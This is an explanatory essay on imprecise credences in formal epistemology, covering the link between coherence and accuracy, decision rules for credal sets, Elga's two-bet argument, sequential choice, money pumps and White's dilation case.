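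In 2016 Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that compared the coherence of people's beliefs with their accuracy in a decision that mattered. In that study, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about the PSA test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates of the base rate, the test's error rates and the chance of cancer given a test result were consistent with Bayes' rule, and then compared the estimates with the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

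This result is compatible with the theorem behind the accuracy argument. The theorem compares a person's credences with a corrected version of them, while the study compares different people, who may differ far more in their knowledge of medicine than in their consistency. The study also found no sign that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. But the men's beliefs about the test did not explain whether they reported taking it, so this decision is weak evidence about whether faults in those beliefs lead to losses.

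An example from Arkes and colleagues illustrates how incoherence can do far less harm than ignorance. Someone with credence 0.01 that HIV causes AIDS and 0.99 that it doesn't is coherent, but has a Brier score of about 1.96, where lower scores are better. Someone whose credences in the same two propositions are 0.999 and 0.01 is incoherent, but scores about 0.0001. The nearest coherent credences would score about 0.00006. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that about 330,000 people died because the South African government held a belief like the first person's and did not provide timely treatment.

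Coherence also takes effort. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, who would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs of beliefs to check them for consistency. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the six years Arkes and colleagues give. Checking pairs would also miss some incoherence, since three credences can be incoherent together even if every pair of them is coherent.

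### Incoherence as a sign of error

Someone who denies that rationality requires coherence can still use incoherence to detect mistakes. If two thermometers in the same room read 18 and 23 degrees, at least one is wrong, and their owner has a reason to check them. Adjusting one to match the other would not help the owner learn the temperature. Likewise, credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain are a reason to look at the forecast again, but their incoherence does not show which credence is mistaken. Joshua, who has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails, knows which one to change only because he knows the coin's chances.

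Coherence is a weak sign that credences are good. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) object to theories that count attitudes as coherent whenever they do not clash, because unrelated attitudes would then qualify. They propose that coherence depends on whether attitudes support one another. The probability axioms require only that credences not clash. For example, credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.2 in rain satisfy the axioms without supporting each other.

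The remaining dispute is about someone who notices that two of their credences clash, checks the evidence again and can't find the mistake. According to Daoust (2023), Kolodny thinks that people who are deliberating should attend only to their evidence or reasons, while Worsnip thinks they should treat incoherent combinations as off limits. On Kolodny's view, the person has no reason to change either credence merely to make the two fit, whereas on Worsnip's view they have to give up one of them, even if nothing in the evidence indicates which.

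## Rules for choosing with imprecise credences

An agent with imprecise credences can be coherent and still have no obvious way to choose, because different options may maximize expected utility under different distributions in its credal set. Suppose an agent's credence in H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and it must choose one of five options whose payoffs are given in utilities.

| Option | If H | If not-H | Expected utility across the credal set |
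|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 3 to 7 |
| b | 0 | 9 | 2.7 to 6.3 |
| c | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| e | 9.5 | 0 | 2.85 to 6.65 |

Option a has the highest expected utility when the credence in H is above 9/19, or about 0.474, and b has the highest when it is below that. At exactly 9/19 the two tie at about 4.74, which is still more than 4.6, so c is never best. Seven rules give these results:

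| Rule | What it tells the agent to do | Permitted options |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | reject an option if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest | a, b, c, e |
| Maximality | reject an option if a single alternative beats it under every distribution | a, b, c |
| E-admissibility | reject an option unless it is best under at least one distribution | a, b |
| Maximin expected utility | choose the option with the highest minimum | c |
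| Maximax expected utility | choose the option with the highest maximum | a |
| Levi's two-step rule | apply E-admissibility, then choose the better worst case | a |
| Midpoint rule | choose as if the credence in H were 0.5 | a |

### Rules that only exclude options

The first three rules do not rank the options they keep or specify how cautious to be. Interval dominance is the weakest because it compares only the options' ranges of expected value. It excludes d, which is worth less than the 4.6 that c guarantees, but it keeps e, although a yields more than e if H is true and the same if H is false. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, avoids this result by first discarding any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. That step would remove d and e before the agent used its credences.

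Walley's rule, maximality, excludes e because a is better at every credence in H from 0.3 to 0.7. It keeps c because a beats c only when that credence is above 0.46, and b beats c only when it is below about 0.489, so neither beats c across the whole range.

E-admissibility, which Troffaes credits to the statistician I. J. Good and to Levi, also excludes c. For every credence in the range, either a or b is better than c, but which one depends on the credence. When there are only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree.

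Troffaes argues for excluding options like c. Suppose the agent can use a random device to choose a with probability 9/19 and b with probability 10/19. The expected utility is then 10 × 9/19 if H is true and 9 × 10/19 if it is false, or about 4.74 either way, so the mixture beats c under every distribution. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option in this way, because under the distribution that makes the option best, the mixture's expected utility is an average of numbers no higher than the option's own. Without a random device, the argument has less force, and the agent might reasonably see c as a compromise that protects it from an expected utility of 3 from a or 2.7 from b.

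All three rules rule out more options as the credal set shrinks, and they never readmit an option they excluded earlier. For example, if new evidence narrowed the credence in H to between 0.5 and 0.7, maximality and E-admissibility would both leave only option a.

### Caution, optimism and the midpoint

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maximin expected utility its best-known formulation in 1989. Troffaes compares following it to playing against an opponent who picks the least favourable distribution in the credal set. The rule is extremely cautious, and an agent who followed it would take a sure 3.01 over option a, whose expected utility could be as high as 7. Maximax is the opposite, and an agent who followed it would turn down a sure 6.99 for a.

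Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed a milder form of maximin in 1982. Their agent ignores probability distributions that are not reliable enough. If only credences from 0.47 to 0.6 are reliable enough, the lowest expected utility of option a rises to 4.7, and the agent chooses a instead of c.

Under Levi's rule, the agent compares worst cases only among the options that pass the first step. Option c has the best worst case of the five, but the first step excludes it, so the agent chooses between a and b. The agent picks a, whose lowest expected utility is 3, compared with 2.7 for b. This result depends on how the agent measures the worst case, since a and b tie at 0 if the agent compares lowest payoffs instead. Elga notes that Levi leaves the second step to the agent's value judgments, and that for some agents the second step adds nothing to the first. Williams (2013), in *Decision making under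 indeterminacy*, suggests another reading, on which any E-admissible option is permissible and the second step is only advice on how to avoid being reckless.

The midpoint rule can lead an agent into a sure loss, a technical flaw separate from the philosophical one that Elga raises. Suppose an agent has no idea which of three horses will win a race, and its credence in each runs from 0 to 1. The midpoints are all 0.5, so for each horse it would pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if that horse wins, spending $150 in total to get back $100. Averaging whole distributions instead of the ends of each range would avoid this loss, but the agent would then choose exactly as someone with precise credences does.

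### Too little guidance or too much precision

Permissive rules can allow a wide range of choices. If an agent's credence that the stranger's next item will be toothpaste runs from 0.1 to 0.8, E-admissibility permits it to pay $79 for a ticket that pays $100 if the item is toothpaste, and also to turn down the same ticket at $11. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that an agent will be unable to decide between options it cannot compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that representing such options was one of the reasons for adopting credal sets.

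An agent who may choose either a or b is not paralysed, because she can simply take one. The more serious complaint is that the theory doesn't determine which one to take. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley accepts this and argues that under severe uncertainty rationality may do no more than rule out some options. For example, engineers must design flood defences before anyone knows how future floods will be distributed, and a design that is optimal according to doubtful probabilities is not guaranteed to succeed. The 2021 book *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* goes further. It lets utilities be imprecise too, permits any act that is best under some admissible pair of probabilities and utilities, and concludes that nothing supports a stricter requirement, provided that the outcomes already include the risk each option carries.

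Stricter rules give more guidance, but Elga argues that they defeat the purpose of imprecise credences. Under the midpoint rule, the agent with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 must value the toothpaste ticket at exactly $45. If the evidence is too weak to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how that evidence could require a price of exactly $45.

Maximin is less exposed to this objection, because it lets the agent decline both sides of the bet at any price between $10 and $80. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, still finds maximin "too precise", because it ranks every pair of options, whereas credal sets were supposed to let an agent leave some pairs unranked. A defender could answer that the ranking is only a policy for acting, so an agent can choose c out of caution without judging it better than a.

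### Acting on one member of the credal set

Several philosophers have looked for a middle way, in which an agent acts on some distribution in its credal set but the theory doesn't specify which. "Caprice", a name Williams takes from Brian Weatherson, is the rule that an option is permissible if and only if it is best under some member of the set. For a single choice, this is the same as E-admissibility with no second step. Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* calls all earlier proposals incoherent and presents its own as a more modest alternative.

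Williams applies Caprice to a puzzle about personal identity. Alpha enters a machine, Omega comes out, and there is no fact about whether they are the same person. Alpha, who cares only about himself, can either invest $100 now so that Omega will receive thousands or keep the money for a last party.

| Alpha's choice | If Alpha is Omega | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |
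| Toss a fair coin to decide | 55 | −95 |

Suppose Alpha's credal set contains two probability distributions, one that assigns probability 1 to his being Omega and one that assigns it probability 0. Caprice permits him to invest or to reject, but forbids the coin toss, which is second-best under both distributions. Maximality permits the toss, because it is better than investing under one distribution and better than rejecting under the other.

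Caprice allows Alpha to invest every time he faces this choice, or never. Williams thinks Alpha's choices should vary when the facts are indeterminate, and adds a rule called Randomize, which says that the chance that Alpha invests should equal the proportion of ways of settling the indeterminacy on which investing is best. Williams distinguishes this from tossing a coin, because Alpha chooses one of the two original options and has no settled disposition beforehand about which it will be.

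To use Randomize, an agent must have a way to weight the members of its credal set. If it applied the rule to the five options and weighted the range from 0.3 to 0.7 uniformly, it would have to choose option a with a chance of about 0.57 and option b with a chance of about 0.43. Elga's complaint about exact prices applies equally to exact chances. Williams designed the rule for vague language, where weights may be easier to justify than when the evidence is thin.

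On Sarah Moss's account, the agent identifies with one distribution in the set and maximizes expected utility by it. An agent who identifies with a credence of 0.6 in H chooses a, and one who identifies with 0.4 chooses b. As Bradley explains Moss's account, the agent may later identify with a different member of the set, but only rarely and never as a strategy. The theory therefore permits the same options as E-admissibility in a single choice but constrains an agent who chooses twice in quick succession.

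In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) also looks beyond the present choice. The agent considers which sequences of choices each option could belong to, and acts to avoid any sequence that no distribution makes best. For a single choice, this rule also permits both a and b. Sud describes a harder puzzle for agents with imprecise credences. *The Best Laid Schemes of Mice and Me* constructs a sequence of three bets in which the rule commits such agents to a bad set of bets.

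Susanna Rinard treats the credal set as a case of vagueness. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, an action is determinately permissible if every distribution in the set permits it and determinately impermissible if none does. When the distributions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. Among the five options, c, d and e are determinately impermissible, and it is indeterminate whether a and b are permissible. Rinard rejects the assumption that a decision theory must classify every action as permissible or impermissible. Her theory describes the agent's predicament but does not resolve it, because the agent has to choose something and no option is determinately permissible.

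### Bradley's counterexample

Moss, Sud and Rinard can all explain why an agent shouldn't refuse both of Elga's bets, which together guarantee a gain. No single distribution makes it best to refuse both, so under their theories refusing both is impermissible, or at least a mistake. Bradley argues that requiring a single distribution to support both choices gives the wrong result when an agent bets twice on Ellsberg's urn.

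As before, a third of the marbles are red, and the split between blue and yellow is unknown. Someone will draw a marble, put it back and draw again. The agent first chooses whether to bet that the first marble will be red or that it will be blue. It then chooses whether to bet that the second will not be red or that it will not be blue. Each winning bet pays 1, and the agent makes both choices before seeing either marble. Someone who prefers known chances will bet on "red" and then on "not red". The expected total from each pair of bets depends on the agent's credence in blue, which is the same for both draws:

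| Bets | Blue at 0.2 | Blue at 1/3 | Blue at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then not red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, then not blue | 1.13 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Blue, then not red | 0.87 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Blue, then not blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever the credence in blue differs from 1/3, some other pair of bets beats "red, then not red". Someone with a stable preference for known chances would have to keep changing which distribution they identified with, and Moss rules out such systematic switching. Sud's rule excludes choosing that sequence, and on Rinard's view, having both preferences is determinately impermissible.

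The exception is a credence of exactly 1/3, at which all four pairs tie. Bradley replies that the preference to be explained is stronger than indifference. If the prize for blue on the first draw rose from 1 to 1.03, many people who prefer known chances would still bet on red. But at a credence of 1/3 the improved bet on blue is worth about 0.343 and the bet on red about 0.333, so a tie no longer explains their choice. Bradley also cites psychological experiments by Curley and Yates as evidence that people do not merely use known chances to break ties.

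Maximin passes Bradley's test, which requires only that a theory permit the common pattern. A maximin agent who considers each choice separately prefers "red" to "blue" and "not red" to "not blue", just as it would with a single draw. One who plans ahead and adds up its winnings may choose either "red, then not red" or "blue, then not blue", because both have an expected total of 1 under every distribution. Bradley is therefore mistaken to say that maximin makes the first pair mandatory for such an agent.

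E-admissibility also permits it if the agent takes the choices one at a time, but the rule then permits refusing both of Elga's bets too. Permission alone doesn't explain why anyone would definitely prefer the known chances. According to *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007), Levi explains this preference by the second step of his rule, which uses security to break ties among the options that survive the first.

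One could instead deny that a theory of imprecise credences must allow Ellsberg's preferences. Bradley finds this close to self-defeating, since these preferences are a common reason for introducing credal sets. This objection is strong against anyone who relies on the preferences, but the argument from the stranger's bag rests only on how little the evidence supports. A defender of that argument can accept that people who prefer known chances in both bets are making a mistake.

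As another solution, Bradley suggests treating bets on two draws differently from Elga's two bets on a single event, but leaves the details to others. Karge (2021), in *A Modified Supervaluationist Framework for Decision-Making*, revises the approach based on vagueness to answer both Elga and Bradley. In any case, the counterexample does not favour precise credences, because an agent who has them and maximizes expected utility fails the same test.

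## Whether imprecise agents choose badly over a series of decisions

Bradley's example of repeated draws suggests that some theories of imprecise credence forbid too much. Elga's example of two bets raises the worry that these theories also permit too much, because they let an agent turn down money it could be certain of winning.

### Elga's two bets

Elga imagines an agent whose credence in H, the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent cares only about money and values each dollar equally. It is offered two bets. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. The agent knows from the start that it will decide whether to take A and then immediately decide whether to take B, and that its opinion about H will not change in between.

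Each bet is equivalent to a $10 ticket that pays $25 if it wins. Bet A wins if H is false, and bet B wins if H is true. Taking both costs $20 and pays $25 whether or not H is true, so the pair guarantees a $5 profit, whereas a Dutch book guarantees a loss. If the credence in H is x, the expected value in dollars is 15 − 25x for A and 25x − 10 for B.

| Bets taken | If H | If not-H | Expected value for x from 0.1 to 0.8 | Best when x is |
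|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 to 12.5 | below 0.4 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 | above 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

As with Levi's two gambles, an agent with a precise credence x in H always accepts at least one bet, since it accepts A if x is below 0.6 and B if x is above 0.4. Elga's main premise is that any rational agent would also accept at least one. He allows it to accept only one, since an agent with credence 0.9 in H would expect to gain $12.50 from B alone. But refusing both is worse than accepting both in every possible case, and the agent can see this in advance.

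A suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence, not only for one that ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. If the range were 0.49 to 0.51, a bookmaker could offer $1 tickets on H and on not-H at 49.5 cents each. Each ticket would be worth its price under some distributions and not under others, but the pair would guarantee a gain of one cent. The sure gain that an agent can miss in this way, per pair of $1 tickets, is always less than the width of its range in dollars, so a slightly imprecise agent can miss only a small gain on each pair.

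### Permissive and strict rules

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to refuse A and then refuse B, because each bet is no better than refusing it under at least one distribution in the credal set. Levi accepted this result for a similar case. He thought that requiring an agent to use the same distribution in both decisions would impose "an excessive rigidity" on its judgments over time. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who, at odds of 1 to 2, would refuse both a bet on an event and a bet against it, and he replied that a coward in this sense may be rational.

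A strict rule, such as the midpoint rule, avoids the result. The agent acts on a credence of 0.45, values A at $3.75 and B at $1.25, and accepts both. But this brings back the exact prices that, in Elga's view, defeat the purpose of imprecise credences. Elga therefore looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves B optional when it is offered alone. He considers three candidates and rejects them all.

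The first is that acting narrows the agent's credence. When the agent refuses A, the range shrinks to 0.6–0.8, and B becomes clearly worth taking. Elga objects that the agent has learned nothing about H. Suppose its credence in rain is imprecise enough that it may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. If acting narrowed its credence, putting on the poncho would make the agent confident of rain, and putting on the jacket would make it confident of dry weather.

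The second rule leaves the agent's credences alone but requires an agent that refuses A to plan to accept B, and then to carry out the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a highly imprecise credence in rain. In one situation, she has just refused A and must decide whether to accept B. In another, she is offered B without ever having been offered A. Her beliefs about rain and the monetary consequences of accepting or refusing B are the same in both situations, yet the planning rule lets her refuse B only in the second. Elga thinks that if breaking a plan does not bother Sally, a rule against it is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

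The third rule applies to whole sequences of choices. Under it, refusing A and refusing B are each permissible, but refusing both is irrational. Elga thinks Sally's case refutes this rule too, because refusing B would make her irrational only if she had earlier refused A.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

These proposals differ over how an agent should take its other choices into account. A myopic agent considers only the present bet. A sophisticated agent predicts what it would choose later and uses that prediction to evaluate its present options. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and follows it, even if it would otherwise choose differently later.

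The difference matters for maximin expected utility. The lowest expected value of A alone is −$5 and that of B alone is −$7.50, so a myopic maximin agent refuses both. In a footnote, Elga originally included maximin among the rules that permit this. However, Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maximin against his argument, and Seidenfeld had pressed similar points in correspondence with him. A sophisticated maximin agent starts with the second decision:

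| Situation when deciding on B | Lowest expected value of accepting B | Lowest expected value of refusing B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has A | 5 | −5 | accept |
| The agent does not have A | −7.5 | 0 | refuse |

The agent can therefore predict that if it accepts A, it will end up with both bets and a guaranteed $5, and that if it refuses A, it will end up with neither bet. So it accepts A, then B. A resolute maximin agent compares the four plans in the first table and also accepts both bets, because that plan has the best worst case.

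Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes his argument, but still objects that it has other odd consequences, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Sally's case is no problem for maximin, because a maximin agent refuses B whether it has refused A or was never offered A. If it has accepted A, it accepts B, but its situation is then different because B protects it from a possible loss.

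Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a sophisticated maximin agent never refuses both bets, whatever its range of credences in H. If its lowest credence in H is above 0.4, the agent will accept B after refusing A. If its lowest credence is 0.4 or less, the lowest expected value of refusing A is at most 0 and the lowest expected value of accepting A is at least 5, so the agent accepts A. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own credal set, is certain that it will choose rationally and keep the same opinion of H, and will remember its first choice.

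Looking ahead helps less if the rule is E-admissibility, because that rule permits the agent to accept or refuse B whatever it did about A. Suppose the agent thinks it will accept B with probability 0.5 whether or not it accepts A. Under the distribution that gives H a probability of 0.8, accepting A has an expected value of 0 and refusing A has one of 5. Refusing A is therefore E-admissible, and so is refusing B afterwards. Chandler proves the same with credences of 0 and 1 in H, although he mistakenly says that refusing A is best under the distribution that gives H a probability of 0, rather than 1. The result also holds for maximality and interval dominance, which are more permissive.

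### Can the agent predict its own choices?

Elga's answer to maximin would not cover other rules, each of which would need its own answer. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, instead challenges the assumption that the agent can predict its second choice. People with imprecise credences often choose on a whim. Someone with a credence of 0.1 to 0.8 in rain will reliably buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains when it is priced at 5 cents, and reliably refuse it at 90 cents. At 45 cents they waver, and neither they nor an onlooker can tell what they will do.

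Bet B is equivalent to buying $1 tickets at 40 cents, which is well inside that range. Mahtani therefore thinks the agent can't normally predict its choice about B, even if it knows its own credences and preferences. In her strengthened argument, a theory must allow for this instability and still explain why it would be irrational to refuse both bets. Maximin doesn't allow for the instability if the agent follows it exactly. If maximin is only an idealized model of people's behaviour, the agent can't rely on it to predict its own choice, and the argument for accepting A fails.

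Wavering can also occur over time. In another of Mahtani's examples, a bookmaker offers someone $1 tickets at 50 cents and 51 cents, and they buy both. The wind blows the betting slips away. Five minutes later, the bookmaker makes the same offers, and this time the person refuses both. Mahtani thinks a rational person might do this, but the narrowing proposal forbids it, because buying the 51-cent ticket should have raised the lower end of their range to at least 0.51. The planning and sequence proposals can allow it if they apply only to series the agent has reason to treat as a whole, such as Elga's announced pair. Defenders of both proposals still have to answer Elga's objection about Sally.

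Mahtani thinks Elga's own view also has a problem. If an agent can have a precise credence and still waver between bets, precision doesn't explain why it would be wrong to refuse both. If precise credences require stable betting, then almost everyone is irrational, in the same everyday sense in which it would be stupid to turn down a certain $5. Saying that only an ideal agent has stable credences would not explain why ordinary people take the money. A simpler explanation is that people notice that the two bets together guarantee $5, and they don't need any credence in rain to want it. Both sides can use this explanation, but it concerns the pair of bets, while Elga asks how an agent's attitude to H should guide each choice.

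### Accepting the first bet as a precaution

An agent that can't predict whether it will accept B can still take that later choice into account when deciding on A. If it accepts A, it will end up with A alone or with both bets, and each of those outcomes is best under some distribution in its credal set. If it refuses A, it may end up with neither bet, which isn't best under any distribution in the set. Sud's rule therefore requires the agent to accept A and lets it either accept or refuse B. The rule is less vulnerable to Mahtani's objection than maximin is, because the agent needs to know only which later choices would be permissible. It also treats Sally's two situations alike, because it depends only on present and future choices.

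Sud considers an objection involving twins, Annie and Anjali. Annie decides on A and receives the winnings from both bets, while Anjali decides on B and cares only about how much money Annie gets. The rule no longer requires Annie to accept A, although her choice has the same financial consequences as before. Sud replies that it also seems less irrational for each twin to refuse one bet than for Annie to refuse both, so who makes the second choice may matter. A more serious limit, which Sud acknowledges, is that the rule does not generalize easily to series in which the agent chooses among three or more bets at a time.

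A similar idea came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible. In July 2026 Vasco Grilo, who agrees that credences should be precise, posted a summary of Elga's paper there. Michael St Jules replied that an agent with imprecise credences should accept A in order to rule out ending up with neither bet. In the thread on Elga's paper, he described this as ordinary backward induction, or reasoning from the last choice to the first, and said it required no commitment to a plan. His argument compares what accepting and refusing A would lead to, given what the agent might later do about B:

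| Choice on B after accepting A | Choice on B after refusing A | Result of accepting A (H, not-H) | Result of refusing A (H, not-H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 5, 5 | 15, −10 |
| Accept | Refuse | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Refuse | Accept | −10, 15 | 15, −10 |
| Refuse | Refuse | −10, 15 | 0, 0 |

In the second row, accepting A is better whether or not H is true, while in the other three neither choice is better in both cases. St Jules proposes ignoring those three rows and deciding by the second. Grilo posted counterarguments that he had asked the language model Claude to write on Elga's behalf. One was that the advantage of accepting A disappears if the agent would make the same choice about B whether or not it had accepted A, as in the first and last rows. St Jules dismissed these as bad arguments and doubted that Elga would make them.

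The counterargument doesn't refute St Jules, who needs only the possibility that the agent will choose as in the second row. But his conclusion requires more than backward induction, which normally starts from a prediction of the last choice. If each later choice is equally likely to go either way, refusing A has an expected value $5 higher at a credence of 0.8 in H, and considering only the second row ignores this. That may be reasonable when the credal set doesn't settle the choice, but it is a tie-breaking principle. Its defenders have to explain why possible regret over one combination should outweigh what the agent expects from the others.

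Another commenter, Evan, argued in the discussion of Elga's paper that an agent who knows about both bets should treat them as one choice among four options and rule out "neither". This works if the agent makes both decisions at once. But in Elga's case, an agent that settles on "B only" and refuses A still has to decide whether to accept B. Evan answered that a rational agent doesn't change its mind without new information, which is a form of resolute choice. He acknowledged that his proposal was close to Elga's sequence rule.

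### Is it irrational to refuse both?

The discussion so far has assumed Elga's premise. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that his assumptions are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without satisfying them. On their view, an agent may be free to refuse both bets. Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise and can only ask readers to imagine someone who refuses both.

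The principle that nobody should choose an option if another is better in every case does not prove the premise because, as Chandler points out, the agent never chooses between "both" and "neither". It first chooses whether to accept A, and then whether to accept B. Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) develops this point into a general theory. In his view, an agent's options are the decisions it can make now, and rationality depends only on its present state of mind. A sequence of actions is not an option, so a sequence that turns out badly does not show that the agent was irrational at any point. This view also undermines Dutch book arguments that involve bets at different times.

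On Hedden's view, a person who refuses both bets is no more irrational than two people who refuse one each. Many people judge the two cases differently, as Sud noted about the twins, so accepting this view means giving up a common intuition. Bradley and Steele's supporters may find that easier because the agent is permitted, but not required, to refuse both bets, and is free to take the $5 instead.

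Sarah Moss makes a more limited case for refusing both bets by comparing imprecise credences to moral dilemmas. Suppose a student is torn between staying with his sick mother and leaving to join the resistance. He decides to stay and sells his train ticket. A month later, after much thought, he decides to leave and buys a ticket at a higher price. He has less money than if he had stuck to either choice throughout, but he need not have been irrational. Moss argues that refusing both bets can also be rational if the agent genuinely changes its mind between them. Signs of a genuine change include the passage of time and psychological effort.

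Mahtani grants this but replies that Elga's case leaves no room for such a change, because the second offer follows immediately and the bets can be about something hardly worth agonizing over. So even on Moss's account, an agent who refused both bets would seem irrational. Moss's comparison shows that some losses over time are excusable, but it doesn't justify an agent who foresees both offers and still refuses both.

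### Money pumps against incomplete preferences

A similar argument targets incomplete preferences directly, whether they result from imprecise credences or from values that are hard to compare. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it with something worse by its own standards than what it started with. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses one to defend completeness, the axiom that makes credences precise in Savage's theorem.

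The bets on the stranger's bag illustrate how such a pump works. Suppose the agent's credence that the next item will be toothpaste runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and it holds a ticket that pays $101 if the item is toothpaste. Someone offers to swap this for a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The agent does not rank either ticket above the other, so it may accept. It is then offered a swap of the coin ticket for one that pays $100 if the item is toothpaste. It does not rank these two either, so it may accept again. It now holds its original bet with a prize $1 smaller, which is worth between 10 and 80 cents less, depending on which probability in the range is used.

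The agent could have refused either swap. This makes the argument weaker than a money pump against someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since that person would want to make every trade. Incomplete preferences only permit the loss. A sophisticated agent might keep its original ticket because it can't be sure of refusing the second swap, but the rule that allows any unranked option doesn't require it to.

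The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already passed up. After giving up the $101 toothpaste ticket, the agent may keep the coin ticket but can't swap it for the $100 toothpaste ticket, though it still has no preference between the coin ticket and the $100 one. An agent that knows the whole series in advance can always follow this policy by starting on a plan that is no worse than any other available plan. It can continue with that plan at every later step, so it never has to accept something worse than what it passed up.

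The policy also handles Elga's bets if the options an agent has passed up include combinations of bets. An agent that refuses A passes up the certain $5 from taking both bets, and refusing B as well would leave it with nothing, so it must accept B. But this is the same result that the planning proposal gives for Sally. Under the policy, whether a choice is permissible depends on options that are no longer available, so two agents with the same beliefs, values and present options may have to choose differently because of their histories. Gustafsson rejects this because he holds that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Defenders of the policy can answer that an agent with incomplete preferences has reason to doubt this principle. Resolute choice theorists similarly argue that people should keep to their plans because those who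 do satisfy their desires better overall.

The policy also has practical drawbacks. An agent must remember what it has turned down, and if it forgets the $101 ticket, it is vulnerable to the pump again. Past choices restrict later ones. After giving up the $101 ticket for the coin ticket, the agent must refuse to swap the coin ticket for any toothpaste ticket with a prize below $101, but may accept one with a prize of $101 or more. Someone who saw only these later choices might conclude that the agent had an exact price for the bet, even though it still had little evidence about the bag.

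## Whether imprecise credences impair learning and accuracy

Elga's argument is about how an agent with imprecise credences bets. Other objections are about how those credences respond to evidence and whether they can count as accurate.

### Dilation

In 2010 Roger White described a game in which looking at a fair coin makes an agent's credence in heads less definite, whatever the coin shows. The agent knows nothing about a proposition X, but White knows whether it is true. He labels one side of the coin "X" and the other "not-X", putting the true label on the heads side, and paints over the original faces so that the agent can't tell which side is heads. Then he tosses the coin. A distribution that gives X a probability of x gives the four possible results these probabilities:

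| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | "X" shows: x/2 | "not-X" shows: (1 − x)/2 |
| Tails | "not-X" shows: x/2 | "X" shows: (1 − x)/2 |

Each label has a probability of 1/2 of showing. If "X" shows, the probability of heads becomes x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x. If "not-X" shows, it becomes 1 − x. Since the agent knows nothing about X, its credal set contains a distribution for every x from 0 to 1. Its credence in heads therefore goes from 1/2 before it looks to the whole range from 0 to 1 afterwards, whichever label it sees. Dilation is this widening of a credence in response to evidence, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

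White objects that the label seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. Joyce's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, treats the credal set as a committee. For a member with credence 0.9 in X, seeing "X" is good evidence of heads, because the true label is on the heads side. For a member with credence 0.1 in X, it is equally good evidence of tails. The label is irrelevant only to a member whose credence in X is exactly 1/2. If several people with precise credences disagreed about X, seeing the label would lead them to disagree about heads, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

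The remaining complaint is that the agent ends up in the same state whatever it sees. Defenders of imprecision reply that only the range for heads is the same. If "X" shows, a member of the credal set with credence 0.9 in heads also has credence 0.9 in X, but if "not-X" shows, it has credence 0.1 in X. The two credal sets therefore differ, and the agent would respond differently in each case if it later learned whether X was true. Its original state was also partly imprecise, since its credence in "heads, and 'X' shows" ranged from 0 to 1/2.

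White also argues that dilation violates the Reflection principle. The agent knows that its credence in heads will soon run from 0 to 1, so Reflection requires it to have that range already. Each committee member satisfies Reflection, because the average of x and 1 − x is 1/2. The violation appears only if the principle applies to the range for heads as a whole. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's reply fails because Joyce's account combined with Reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of imprecise credences must then either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept that the rational credences in White's case are precise. Beatrice had an excuse for violating Reflection, because she might reason badly later, but this agent expects to conditionalize perfectly.

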